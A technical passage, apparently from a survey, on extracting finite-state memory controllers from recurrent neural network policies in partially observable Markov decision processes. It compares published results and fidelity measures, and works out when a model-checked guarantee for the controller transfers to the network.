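The minimum is over the states s with O(s) = z, and p*(s′) is the success probability the model checker just computed for the next state s′. The adjusted teacher must take the same action in states with the same observation, so it no longer relies on information the agent cannot have.

Let q be the probability that the controller turns left at the junction. It succeeds with probability q from junction-L and 1 − q from junction-R. The lower of these two probabilities is largest at q = 1/2. Changing a controller that always turns left to q = 1/2 raises its worst-case success probability from 0 to 1/2.

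The program uses only the current observation, so it cannot make the turn depend on the cue. In the corridor, the adjusted teacher is worse than the original because it turns at random, and runs recorded from it would teach the network to ignore the cue. The preprint of the 2020 paper describes a simpler procedure, in which Carr and colleagues start the original teacher in the critical states. The runs from cue-R then teach the correct turn, but those that start in a corridor cell or at the junction still contain no cue.

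Retraining nevertheless improved the controllers in the experiments. In a 5 × 5 Navigation task and two others, performance rose and the number of critical states fell over the rounds, with most of the improvement in the first eight. Carr and colleagues did not compare these runs with an equal number of ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much the choice of starting states contributed.

### More data or more memory

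A controller can fail because the network learned the wrong behaviour or because the extraction lost something the network knew. More training data may fix the first problem, and more memory nodes may fix the second. Carr and colleagues use the entropy of the controller's action choices to decide which to try. For a distribution μ over the set of actions A, the entropy is

H(μ) = −Σ_a μ(a) · log_|A| μ(a)

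H is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if it chooses uniformly among all actions. The test averages H over the critical pairs and compares the result with a threshold η, such as 0.5.

If the average is above η, the controller is acting almost arbitrarily where its choices matter. Carr and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is extrapolating from situations it has not seen, so they add training data. If the average is at most η, they add memory, or training data if the controller has already reached its maximum size.

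This is the 2021 version of the rule. In the introduction to their 2020 paper, Carr and colleagues call for more training when the entropy is high, but in the outline they call for more memory in that case. Their worked example agrees with the 2021 version. A one-node controller that always goes up has entropy 0 at its two critical pairs, so they add a node, and the two-node controller satisfies the specification.

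The test can recommend the wrong remedy because it uses only the controller. Suppose one corridor network never learned to store the cue, while another stores it perfectly but the QBN rounds all its hidden states to the same code. Both can produce the same one-node controller, which turns left or right with equal probability. The test must then recommend the same remedy for both, although only the first network needs more training.

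In this case it selects more memory. The entropy at each junction state is log₃ 2 ≈ 0.63, since the corridor has three actions. The four critical pairs in the cue and corridor states have only one legal action, so their entropy is 0. The average over the six is about 0.21, and including the trap would lower it further. More memory helps the second network but not the first, for which the loop would add nodes up to the maximum and only then record new runs. This mistake wastes time but cannot lead to a false guarantee, because the model checker evaluates every new controller.

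Carr and colleagues found that entropy fell as they added training runs, which supports the first half of the rule. With many runs, controllers with more nodes had lower entropy, but with few runs they often had higher entropy, probably because the network had not yet learned a consistent memory update for the additional nodes to represent. Carr and colleagues did not test whether the entropy rule works better than a simpler one, such as alternating between the two remedies.

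### A specification with its own memory

Some specifications require the agent to remember what it has already done. In the Delivery task, the agent must visit cell G1 and then cell G2, written ♦(G1 ∧ ♦G2). The right direction from a given cell depends on whether the agent has already been to G1, so even the teacher, which observes the full state, needs memory.

The 2021 version puts that memory into the model. Standard software translates the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that moves from state to state according to which atomic propositions are true at each step. The automaton has a list of pairs (L, K) of state sets. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, the automaton visits some state in L infinitely often and the states in K only finitely often.

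The Slippery task has the specification □♦G1 ∧ □♦G2 ∧ ¬♦X, which requires the agent to go back and forth between G1 and G2 forever without hitting an obstacle X. The four automaton states "next G1", "next G2", "round completed" and "collided" are enough. The automaton moves to "round completed" when the agent reaches G2 after G1, and the agent must then reach G1 again. Once the automaton enters "collided", it stays there. The single pair has L = {round completed} and K = {collided}.

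The product of the POMDP and the automaton is a larger POMDP, whose states are pairs ⟨s, q⟩ of an environment state and an automaton state. The environment moves as before, and the automaton moves according to the propositions that hold in the environment. Adding a controller induces a chain whose states are triples ⟨s, n, q⟩. Every run of a finite chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set over and over. The probability of satisfying the LTL formula is therefore the probability of reaching such a set that, for at least one pair, contains a state from L and none from K.

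The product changes both the training runs and the counterexamples. The teacher now sees the automaton state, so it can head for G1 before the first visit and for G2 afterwards without any memory of its own. The critical set consists of triples that include the automaton state, instead of pairs. Suppose a controller for the Delivery task always finds G1 but often gets lost on the way to G2. A cell between the two may be harmless before the visit to G1 and critical after it. If the controller is in the same memory node both times, the two situations have the same pair of cell and node but different triples. New runs can then start in that cell with G1 already visited, so the network practises the part of the task that it gets wrong.

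Specifications that only ask the agent to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles gain nothing from the product, since they are already reachability problems.

### Results in 2020

Carr and colleagues compared the extracted controllers with the handwritten ones and with two solvers that do not use neural networks, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP. PRISM-POMDP approximates the set of beliefs and can check temporal-logic specifications. SolvePOMDP plans for expected cost. Each program had 12 GB of memory and at most 100,000 seconds to run.

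The three families of tasks take place in grids:

- In Maze(c), the agent detects only the walls next to it and must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The maze has c + 2 rows.
- In Grid(c), the agent starts at a random place in a c × c grid and recognizes its position only at the goal. It must also get there in as few steps as possible.
- In Navigation(c), the agent must cross a c × c grid without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random. It sees only obstacles near it.

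The table shows costs for Maze and Grid, where lower is better, and success probabilities for Navigation, where higher is better. The brackets give the number of memory nodes and the time in seconds.

| Task | Extracted memory | Handwritten memory | PRISM-POMDP | SolvePOMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 4.33 (2 nodes, 80 s) | 4.31 (2 nodes, 31 s) | 4.30 (0.1 s) | 4.30 (0.3 s) |
| Maze(2) | 5.34 (3 nodes, 114 s) | 5.31 (3 nodes, 47 s) | 5.23 (2 s) | 5.23 (0.7 s) |
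| Maze(5) | 13.29 (3 nodes, 160 s) | 14.40 (6 nodes, 68 s) | 13.00, a bound (4,111 s) | 12.04 (134 s) |
| Maze(10) | 23.02 (5 nodes, 210 s) | 100.21 (11 nodes, 158 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| Grid(3) | 2.90 (3 nodes, 87 s) | 2.90 (2 nodes, 39 s) | 2.88 (2 s) | 2.88 (0.1 s) |
| Grid(4) | 4.20 (7 nodes, 124 s) | 4.32 (3 nodes, 80 s) | 4.13 (1,033 s) | 4.13 (0.7 s) |
| Grid(5) | 5.91 (9 nodes, 250 s) | 6.62 (4 nodes, 91 s) | out of memory | 5.42 (2 s) |
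| Grid(10) | 12.92 (9 nodes, 1,031 s) | 13.63 (9 nodes, 268 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| Grid(25) | 35.32 (16 nodes, 6,514 s) | 531.05 (24 nodes, 622 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| Navigation(4) | 0.92 (8 nodes, 160 s) | 0.92 (8 nodes, 80 s) | 0.93, a bound (1,035 s) | not applicable |
| Navigation(5) | 0.95 (8 nodes, 312 s) | 0.92 (8 nodes, 253 s) | out of memory | not applicable |
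| Navigation(10) | 0.90 (8 nodes, 2,561 s) | 0.85 (4 nodes, 1,471 s) | out of memory | not applicable |
| Navigation(20) | 0.98 (9 nodes, 8,173 s) | 0.96 (4 nodes, 7,068 s) | out of memory | not applicable |

Extracting the memory helped most on the large problems. In Maze(10), a five-node extracted controller needed 23 steps on average, while an eleven-node handwritten one needed 100, so a shortage of nodes does not explain the handwritten controller's worse result. In Grid(10), both controllers had nine nodes and the extracted one was about 5% better. On the two smallest mazes, the handwritten controllers were slightly better and took less than half the time.

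Carr and colleagues write that the extracted controllers are within 2% of the optimum, but their table does not support this. A solver finished on seven of the thirteen problems. The extracted controller came within 2% of the best solver on four of them (Maze(1), Grid(3), Grid(4) and Navigation(4)), but was 2.1% worse on Maze(2), 9% worse on Grid(5) and 10% worse on Maze(5). The optimum is at least as good as what a solver's policy achieves, so the gaps to the optimum are at least this large. On the other six problems the optimum is unknown, so we can't tell how close the controllers came.

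The method's advantage is that it can handle larger problems. SolvePOMDP took two seconds on Grid(5), compared with 250 for the loop, but both solvers ran out of memory on Maze(10), which has only 38 states. The loop produced a checked controller for Navigation(20), which has 160,000 states.

### Results in 2021

The 2021 experiments added the Delivery and Slippery tasks, larger grids and the version with the automaton. The table shows the average number of steps for Delivery and success probabilities for the other two, with times in seconds in brackets.

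| Task | States | PRISM-POMDP | Handwritten memory | Extracted | Extracted, with automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(3) | 333 | 0.84 (74) | 0.74 (14) | 0.80 (123) | 0.80 (100) |
| Navigation(20) | 798,040 | out of memory | 0.96 (4,712) | 0.98 (8,173) | 0.98 (10,574) |
| Navigation(30) | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.95 (25,191) | 0.97 (61,350) | out of time |
| Delivery(4) | 80 | 6.00 (29) | 6.02 (35) | 6.04 (94) | 6.01 (120) |
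| Delivery(5) | 125 | 8.00 (102) | 8.11 (78) | 8.13 (150) | 8.04 (180) |
| Slippery(4) | 460 | 0.90 (5) | 0.78 (68) | 0.80 (180) | 0.85 (201) |
| Slippery(5) | 730 | 0.93 (83) | 0.89 (84) | 0.89 (213) | 0.91 (355) |
| Slippery(20) | 11,980 | out of memory | 0.99 (1,580) | 0.99 (2,385) | 0.99 (3,312) |

The largest problem the loop solved, Navigation(30), has about four million states in this table. That is about five times the 810,000 combinations of agent and obstacle position, so the count appears to include more than the POMDP's own states. The largest Navigation grid PRISM-POMDP could solve was Navigation(4), which has 1,088 states in the same table. The claimed size advantage of three orders of magnitude therefore holds for this comparison. The loop took 17 hours on Navigation(30), and every version of it exceeded the time limit on Navigation(40).

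Carr and colleagues repeat the claim of being within 2% of the optimum, and the new results contradict it too. On Slippery(4), the extracted controller reached 0.80, or 0.85 with the automaton added, while PRISM-POMDP reached 0.90. The extracted controller's success probability on Navigation(10) is also 0.90 in the 2020 paper but 0.85 in the 2021 paper, with the same running time to the hundredth of a second, so at least one of the two results must be an error.

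The automaton improved results on the small Delivery and Slippery tasks. It made no difference to success on Slippery(20), where even the handwritten controller reached 0.99. Carr and colleagues estimate that the automaton increases computation time by about 150%, but their table shows increases of 11% to 132% on the Delivery and Slippery tasks, most of them below 70%.

Model checking took little of the total time on small problems. In Navigation(5), training took 66% of the time, extraction 26% and model checking less than 1%. Extraction and checking took a larger share of the time on larger problems. Navigation(40) ran out of time mainly because of building and checking the induced chain.

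Adding memory nodes improved the controllers, but performance levelled off at between six and eight nodes in most tasks, and at about two in Navigation(4). Carr and colleagues therefore set the maximum to eight for most of their experiments. In RockSample[7, 8], a rover has to decide which of eight rocks in a 7 × 7 grid are worth drilling. The best one-node controller drilled nothing and drove straight to the exit, for a reward of 10, while the automatically extracted controller with more memory reached 19.53.

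The method is still weakest on RockSample, for the reason shown by the covered sign example. The rover can check a rock with a noisy sensor before drilling, but the fully observable teacher is given which rocks are good, so it never checks. Carr and colleagues made the agent check the closest rock occasionally, a workaround they describe as far from optimal. The table compares rewards, where higher is better.

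| Task | Extracted memory | Handwritten memory | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample[4, 4] | 16.11 (114 s) | 17.71 (35 s) | 18.04 (0.4 s) |
| RockSample[5, 5] | 15.00 (251 s) | 18.40 (44 s) | 19.23 (621 s) |
| RockSample[7, 8] | 19.53 (2,146 s) | 20.32 (861 s) | 21.46, a bound (20,458 s) |

The extracted controllers were 9% to 22% worse than the planner, and worse than the handwritten controllers on all three tasks. They were faster than the planner on the two larger tasks.

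### Sound but incomplete

The loop is sound because the model checker evaluates the controller itself. Carr and colleagues use a teacher with unrealistic knowledge, a network that copies it imperfectly and a rounding step that loses information, but none of these can make a bad controller pass the check. An engineer can also keep the best controller from any round, even if later ones are worse. Carr and colleagues remark that the controller's guarantee does not carry over directly to the network.

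The loop is incomplete, meaning it can fail to find a satisfactory controller even when one exists. Part of this is unavoidable, since no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether a satisfactory policy exists. To make sure the loop ends, Carr and colleagues stop it after a fixed number of rounds, or when a round brings too little improvement. In their experiments, they always ran ten rounds and looked for the best value, without stopping at a threshold.

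The loop also fails on some problems that are not hard in this sense. In the corridor with the covered sign, two nodes are enough, but the teacher never supplies a run in which the agent lifts the cloth, so neither more rounds with the same teacher nor more nodes will help. If the loop fails, an engineer therefore learns little about whether the specification can be met.

Hudák and colleagues wanted to compare their method with this one in 2026 but could not run it. They instead compared their controllers with those of SAYNT, a solver that does not use neural networks, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict the 2021 results. They criticize the loop for training on policies for the fully observable problem and for giving the user too little control over the controller's size. During training, their own agent sees only what the controller will see, so it can learn that lifting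 the cloth helps.

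## Measuring how closely the controller matches the network

Hudák and colleagues report that their controllers perform almost as well as the networks they were extracted from. Two policies can perform equally well and still behave differently, so a researcher who wants to use the controller in place of the network also needs to measure how similarly they behave. The available measures can give very different results for the same pair of policies.

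### Agreement on actions

The simplest measure is the share of steps at which the controller and the network choose the same action. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) defines a version for classifiers. The fidelity of an extracted automaton is the share of test strings that it classifies the same way as its network, while its accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly. If the automaton and the network are both 90% accurate, their fidelity can be anything from 80% to 100%, depending on how many of their mistakes they share. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* points out that accuracy is the right measure for approximating an unknown language, and fidelity for understanding the network.

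Policies with memory have to be compared after whole histories. A researcher can record runs of the network, feed the same observations to the controller, and compare the two actions at each step. If the controller updates its memory at random, the history does not determine its node, so the researcher has to track a weight w(n) for each node. After observation z and action a, the new weights are

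w′(n′) = (1/c) · Σ_n w(n) · α(a | n, z) · δ(n′ | n, z, a)

where c makes the weights sum to one. The controller's action probabilities are then the average over the nodes, using these weights. In the corridor, the controller that switches nodes with probability 0.05 per cell has weights of 0.95 and 0.05 after a left cue and one corridor cell, and 0.905 and 0.095 after two. It therefore turns left with probability 0.95 or 0.905, exactly like the network that turns left with probability (1 + h)/2.

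Per-step agreement can be high even if the policies differ in the only decision that matters. Suppose the network always turns correctly at the junction, while the controller always turns left and so fails in half of the runs. The policies differ only at the junction in those runs, and a run takes six steps on average, so they agree on 92% of steps. In a longer corridor, where each step has a 0.02 probability of reaching the junction, they would agree on 99%.

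Leaving out steps with only one legal action helps here, because agreement at the junction alone is 50%. Some choices matter much more than others. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) therefore trains a simple policy to imitate a complex one, giving extra weight to the actions that are crucial to the expected return. A fidelity measure could use similar weights.

A high agreement rate also means little if the network hardly varies its actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled memoryless game-playing networks into decision trees and regression models. One of the networks took the same action throughout its recorded runs in MsPacman, so every model matched it trivially.

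### Whose runs

A researcher can compare the two policies step by step on runs of either the network or the controller. The choice matters once the policies act differently, because after that they reach different situations.

The faulty corridor network shows how large the effect can be. The network stands still forever if it reaches the junction after twelve or more cells, which happens in about 7% of runs, while the controller obtained by rounding inside the loop always turns correctly. Suppose the researcher cuts off every run after 600 steps. On the controller's runs, the two policies disagree only at the last step of those 7% of runs, so they agree on 99% of all steps. On the network's runs, each stuck run adds more than 580 steps at which the network stands still and the controller would turn. These steps outnumber all the others, so agreement falls to 13%. Averaging agreement within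 each of the network's runs first, and then across runs, would give 93%.

The table compares this pair with two others in the corridor. A run ends at the goal, in the trap, or after 600 steps.

| Network | Controller | Agreement per step, network's runs | Agreement per step, controller's runs | Success of network and controller | Runs with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always turns left | always turns right | 83% | 83% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0% |
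| always turns correctly | always turns left | 92% | 92% | 1 and 0.5 | 50% |
| gets stuck after 12 cells | always turns correctly | 13% | 99% | 0.93 and 1 | 93% |

The columns do not all rank the pairs in the same order. In the first pair, the controller and the network have identical success probabilities but never take the same actions throughout a run. The third pair has by far the lowest agreement on the network's runs but the highest on the controller's.

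Extraction methods mostly learn from the network's runs, so a controller is fitted to little data from situations that only its own mistakes lead to. It may make another mistake there, and the errors can build up over a run. *DAgger*, an imitation learning algorithm, addresses this by also collecting states that the imitator visits and labeling them with the original policy's actions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to distill a policy into a decision tree. The same labeling could measure fidelity on a controller's runs, since a network can output an action after any history.

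With either choice of runs, agreement has to be estimated from samples, even when the controller's success probability is exact. The model checker can compute how often the controller visits each pair of environment state and node, but the network's action depends on its hidden state, which is not part of the pair.

### Comparing probabilities

Comparing sampled actions does not work for policies that act at random. If a network turns left with probability 1/2, even a perfect copy will match a left turn only half the time. Comparing the most probable actions avoids this problem but can also mislead. By this measure, a network that turns left with probability 0.51 matches a controller that does so with probability 0.99, but not one that does so with probability 0.49.

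The total variation distance uses the whole distribution. For action probabilities p and q after the same history, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. In the example, it is 0.48 for the first controller and 0.02 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second as the closer match.

Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)), which is more sensitive to rare actions. These may be the important ones for a safety specification. If the network brakes with probability 0.001 after some history and the controller never brakes, the total variation distance can be as small as 0.001, but the divergence is infinite.

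Hudák and colleagues minimize the cross-entropy, which is the divergence plus the entropy of the network's choices, so its value alone does not show how close the controller is to the network. If the network turns left with probability 0.95, a perfect copy has a cross-entropy of about 0.2. But if the network always turns left, a cross-entropy of 0.2 means that the controller turns left with probability only 0.82. Hudák and colleagues record the network's actions but not their probabilities, so the two cases cannot be told apart directly from their data. An engineer with access to the network could also record the probabilities, as Koul and colleagues do for fine-tuning.

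Averages of these distances still depend on whose runs supply the histories.

### Return and success probability

The most common measure is the difference between the two policies' returns, or between their probabilities of meeting the specification. Each policy produces its own runs, so there is no need to choose one policy's runs for the comparison. The difference also measures what the engineer cares about most. However, it reduces each policy's behaviour to one number, so different errors can cancel out.

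Return and agreement can even rank controllers in opposite orders. In the game LunarLander, Qian and colleagues distilled one network into a decision tree that chose the same action in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression that did so in 73.0%. The tree earned 45.6% of the network's return, while the logistic regression earned 198.4%. A linear regression earned −1,471% because its errors accumulated over an episode until the lander crashed. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, had found a similar mismatch in Atari games, where one model had 82.9% agreement but low performance, and another had 54.7% agreement but superior performance. These policies have no memory, so the mismatch does not depend on how an extraction method handles hidden states.

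As the logistic regression shows, an imitator can outperform the policy it imitates. Extracted automata can too: *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found some that did not fully represent their networks but classified longer strings more accurately than the networks did. The rounded corridor controller has the same advantage. Such an improvement helps a researcher who only wants a good controller, but it still counts as a mismatch with the network.

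### Agreement over whole runs

A stricter measure is the share of runs in which the two policies agree at every step. This share can be low even when the policies rarely disagree. If they have an independent 1% chance of disagreeing at each step, they agree throughout 37% of 100-step runs and 0.2% of 600-step runs.

For deterministic policies, it does not matter whose runs the researcher uses. Until the first disagreement, both policies take the same actions and face the same chances, so a run without any disagreement is equally probable under both. For policies that act at random, the corresponding measure is the overlap between their distributions over runs:

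Σ_r min(P_network(r), P_controller(r))

The sum is over all possible runs r. For the corridor network that turns left with probability (1 + h)/2 and a controller that always turns correctly, the overlap is 6/7, or about 86%, although the two policies' action distributions differ by only 2.4% per step on average. The overlap is hard to estimate for long runs because it requires the probability of each complete run under both policies, which can be very small.

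Papazov and colleagues use the strict standard for models that learn arithmetic from an expert program's actions. A model passes at a given number of digits only if it chooses the expert's next action at every step on ten random inputs of that length. They also test inputs made of a single repeated digit, because an earlier model, the Neural GPU, did very well on random binary numbers but failed on symmetric inputs and those with long carries. A controller's rare failures may similarly depend on particular histories, such as walking down an unusually long corridor, that random runs seldom include.

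If the controller and the network agree throughout ten independent runs, the true share of runs with a disagreement could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 2,000 independent runs without a disagreement, the upper bound falls to 0.15%. These bounds apply only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones.

### Lexpop's comparison on single POMDPs

Hudák and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how well a controller preserves its network's value, which is its expected reward or success probability. They compared values on seven POMDPs, the largest with 520,000 states. For each POMDP, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and extracted two controllers from each network, one with their surrogate and one with Alergia, using the same recorded runs for both. Because the solver SAYNT's results do not vary, they ran it only once per POMDP, giving it 30 minutes.

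The table gives the average of the middle half of the ten results. Higher values are better throughout, and those for intercept, evade and drone are success probabilities. The numbers in brackets are the average number of memory nodes; the surrogate's controllers all had three.

| POMDP | States | Network | Surrogate | Alergia | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.52 (20) | 8.59 |
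| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −51.49 (6) | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −7.70 | −8.07 (5) | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −13.76 (11) | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 (6) | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 (4) | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 (5) | 0.40 |

The surrogate's controllers came within 5% of the recurrent network's value on every POMDP, and within about 1% on four. Alergia lost almost 10% on both network tasks. The surrogate was significantly better than Alergia on those two tasks and on rocks-16 and intercept-16, with no significant difference on the other three.

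These tasks seem to need little memory, since three-node controllers come so close. Carr and colleagues likewise saw an early plateau as they added nodes. The gaps are larger when one controller has to work for a whole family of POMDPs.

Both kinds of controller beat SAYNT in all ten trials on the five largest POMDPs. On the large models, SAYNT relied mainly on its initial memoryless policy and could not improve it in the time available.

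On rocks-16, SAYNT did better than the surrogate, with a value of −36.91 against −48.70. Most of this gap arose because the network had learned a worse policy than the one SAYNT found with full knowledge of the model. The controller lost only 0.53 compared with its network, so it matches the network closely by the value measure.

The average also doesn't show how much the extracted controllers can vary in quality, even when the networks are nearly equally good. On maze-10, the middle half of the ten networks had values within 0.03 of one another, but the middle half of the surrogate's controllers had a range of 0.47.

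Storm computed each controller's value in the table exactly from the model, while the network's value is an estimate from simulation. Hudák and colleagues ran 512 simulations in parallel for 600 steps, which usually produced more than 2,000 episodes, and counted any episode they had to cut off as a failure. For a success probability of 0.61, an estimate from 2,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.011. The drone gap of 0.03 is therefore unlikely to be noise, particularly as the table averages several networks, but the evade gap of 0.01 could be.

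Counting unfinished episodes as failures also introduces a bias that more simulations would not remove. If a network sometimes needs more than 600 steps to reach its goal, the estimate of its success probability is too low, and the true gap to its controller may be larger than the table shows. The exact values for the controllers have no such step limit. To check the simulator, Hudák and colleagues also ran the extracted controllers in it and found values close to the exact ones, which suggests that the bias is small for the controllers.

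Illegal actions may also account for part of each gap, because the simulator replaced them when evaluating the network, while Hudák and colleagues removed them from the runs used for extraction.

None of these results measures how often the controller and the network act alike. On maze-10, the two extraction methods gave nearly equal values with 3 and 20 nodes, but the two controllers may still behave differently from each other and from the network. Hudák and colleagues could have measured agreement on runs not used for extraction with little extra effort.

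### How minimization can mislead

A controller can match a network's score without matching its behaviour, as the machines re-examined by Danesh and colleagues show. They tested decision points by pruning branches one by one, checking only whether the score held up and not trying to preserve behaviour. In MsPacman, this removed all 34 decision points from one machine, and its score rose from 3,060 to 3,080. The pruned machine ignores the screen entirely, so it behaves differently from the original.

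Minimization changes a machine in the opposite direction. The table shows five of their machines before and after minimization, with the number of decision points in brackets. The score did not change for any of them.

| Game | Score | Nodes before | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 60 | 630 (5) | 4 (3) |
| Breakout | 404 | 2,479 (4) | 8 (8) |
| MsPacman | 3,060 | 895 (34) | 9 (9) |
| SeaQuest | 2,580 | 2,167 (46) | 16 (16) |
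| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,700 (102) | 30 (30) |

Before minimization, the Breakout machine responds to the screen in four of its 2,479 nodes and otherwise follows a fixed sequence. After minimization, it has eight nodes and responds to the screen in all of them. Someone who looked only at the minimized machine would conclude that the policy constantly reacts to the screen and needs hardly any memory, which is what Koul and colleagues concluded about Pong.

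Measuring fidelity on recorded runs would not reveal the problem. Minimization keeps every filled entry of the transition table, so on those runs the small machine takes the same actions as the large one, with the same score and perfect agreement per step and over whole runs. The machines differ only in the empty entries, which a deterministic game that always follows the same course never uses.

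In the minimized MsPacman machine, a single node can merge very different situations. The observations leaving one node include frames from the start of the game, when most of the rewards are still there, and from near the end, when few are left. They also include frames from the middle of the game, both with and without a ghost close to the player.

Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with networks trained by R2D2, a stronger reinforcement learning algorithm. These networks scored about 10,000 in MsPacman, and pruning again removed every decision point from their machines without lowering the score. The finding therefore holds for more than one training method, though it may be specific to deterministic games. In LunarLander, where the starting conditions vary, one machine kept 230 of its 249 decision points after pruning.

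A researcher can test what a network uses to choose actions by changing the observation while keeping the hidden state fixed, then changing the hidden state while keeping the observation fixed. If only the second change affects the network's actions, they depend on memory rather than the current observation. Some of these combinations of hidden state and observation may never occur in the environment. Those that cannot occur still matter for explaining the network, but a comparison meant to support verification can leave them out because they do not affect the probability of meeting the specification.

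## Whether a guarantee for the controller holds for the network

Suppose a model checker confirms that an extracted controller meets its specification, and the engineer wants to run the network that the controller came from. The reasoning would be:

1. The controller meets the specification in the model.
2. The controller closely imitates the network.
3. Therefore the network meets the specification in the model.

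The model checker proves statement 1, and fidelity measurements can support statement 2, but statement 3 does not follow from them. Carr and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the controller's guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network, since the controller is only a prediction extracted from it.

### A close match that misses the threshold

Rounding inside the loop of the faulty corridor network gives a controller that reaches the goal with probability 1, which meets the requirement of 0.95. The network itself gets stuck after twelve or more corridor cells, so it reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 0.931 and violates the specification.

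On the controller's runs, the two policies agree on 98.9% of decisions. A run averages six decisions and 0.069 disagreements. This is a close match by most standards, so statements 1 and 2 are true and statement 3 is false.

The percentage doesn't measure how much a single disagreement can affect the outcome. If the corridor is longer, so that each step leads to the junction with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, the controller still always succeeds and agreement falls only from 98.9% to 98.5%. But 78% of runs now have at least twelve corridor cells, and the network's success probability falls to 0.215.

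A failed check of the controller is not evidence that the network is unsafe, either. Rounding the network's recorded hidden states afterwards gave a controller that loses the cue in some runs and succeeds with probability at most 0.895. If the specification required 0.92, this controller would fail and the network would pass.

### What does transfer

A weaker version of the argument is valid. Imagine running the network and the controller side by side in the same environment, with the same chance events. After each shared history, both draw an action in a way that makes the two actions match as often as possible. If the network's action probabilities are p and the controller's are q, the highest possible probability of a match is

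Σ_a min(p(a), q(a)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

where TV is the total variation distance. Probability theory calls such a joint construction a coupling. While the actions match, both policies see the same observations, so a run without a mismatch has the same outcome for both, whatever the specification requires of it. The probabilities of meeting the specification can therefore differ only through runs that contain a mismatch:

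|P_network(φ) − P_controller(φ)| ≤ P(the actions ever differ)

The right-hand side is at most the expected sum of the distances along the controller's runs:

P(the actions ever differ) ≤ E_controller[Σ_t TV(p_t, q_t)]

This holds because if the controller and the network first differ at step t, they agreed at every earlier step, so the history up to that point is one that the controller produces. The same reasoning works with the network's runs, so an engineer can use whichever sum is smaller.

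In the corridor, the distance is 1 at the junction after twelve or more cells and 0 everywhere else. The expected sum of distances along the controller's runs is 0.069, so the network must succeed with probability at least 1 − 0.069 = 0.931, which is exactly its actual success probability. The expected sum along the network's runs is infinite, because a network that gets stuck disagrees with the controller at every later step.

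A valid argument therefore replaces "closely imitates" with a number d, an upper limit on the expected sum of distances per run. If the controller's success probability exceeds the threshold by at least d, the network meets the specification too. The corridor controller exceeds the threshold by 0.05, which is less than its d of 0.069, so the engineer cannot falsely conclude that the network meets the specification.

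The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A network that always turns left and a controller that always turns right disagree at every junction, so d = 1 and the bound allows any difference in their success probabilities, even though both succeed with probability 1/2.

A more exact comparison takes into account what each disagreement costs. The model checker has already computed the controller's success probability x from every pair of environment state and memory node. Let g_t be the expected change in x caused by the network's choice at step t. If the controller updates its memory deterministically and every run of the network ends, then

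P_network(goal) = x_0 + E_network[Σ_t g_t]

where x_0 is the controller's success probability at the start. For the controller that always turns right, x is 0 on the left side of the corridor and 1 on the right side. A network that always turns left raises x from 0 to 1 at one junction and lowers it from 1 to 0 at the other. The two changes cancel out, and the formula gives the correct value of 1/2.

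The formula is correct only if runs end. When the faulty network stands still at the junction, x stays at 1, since the controller would still turn correctly from there. Every g_t is then 0, so the formula would give the network a success probability of 1. The engineer has to subtract the 0.069 probability of runs that never end.

### Small differences over long runs

If the distance is at most e after every history, the two policies agree at each step with probability at least 1 − e, given that they have agreed so far. Over T steps, the probability that they ever differ is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T. The table shows how quickly this bound grows.

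| Distance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.45 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.058 |

A distance of 0.01 per step, which would count as excellent fidelity, guarantees almost nothing after 100 steps. To lose at most 0.05 over 100 steps, the distance must be at most about 0.0005 at every step. Over 600 steps, where Hudák and colleagues cut off their simulations, it must be below 0.00009.

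A tighter proof would not remove these limits. If a network takes a fatal action with probability e at every step and its controller never does, their success probabilities over T steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)^T.

When runs have no fixed length, the difference is at most e times the expected number of steps in the controller's runs, which the model checker can compute as an expected cost. In the corridor, the bound is 6e.

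The harder problem is to prove that e holds after every history, because a sample of runs gives only an average over the sampled histories. In principle, for each pair in the induced Markov chain, the engineer could find the largest distance over all hidden states that the network can have there. With these distances as costs, the expected total cost from the model checker would be a valid d.

Adding nodes to the controller can make the guarantee for the network much stronger, even if they never change an action. The two-node corridor controller is in node nL at the left junction however long the corridor was, and after some of those histories the network stands still. That pair of junction and node therefore has cost 1, and since every run passes a junction, d = 1. A larger controller could count the corridor cells up to twelve and still always turn correctly. Only the nodes with a full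 count would have cost 1, and d would fall to 0.069. None of the extraction methods described so far computes such costs.

### Requirements that a small difference can break

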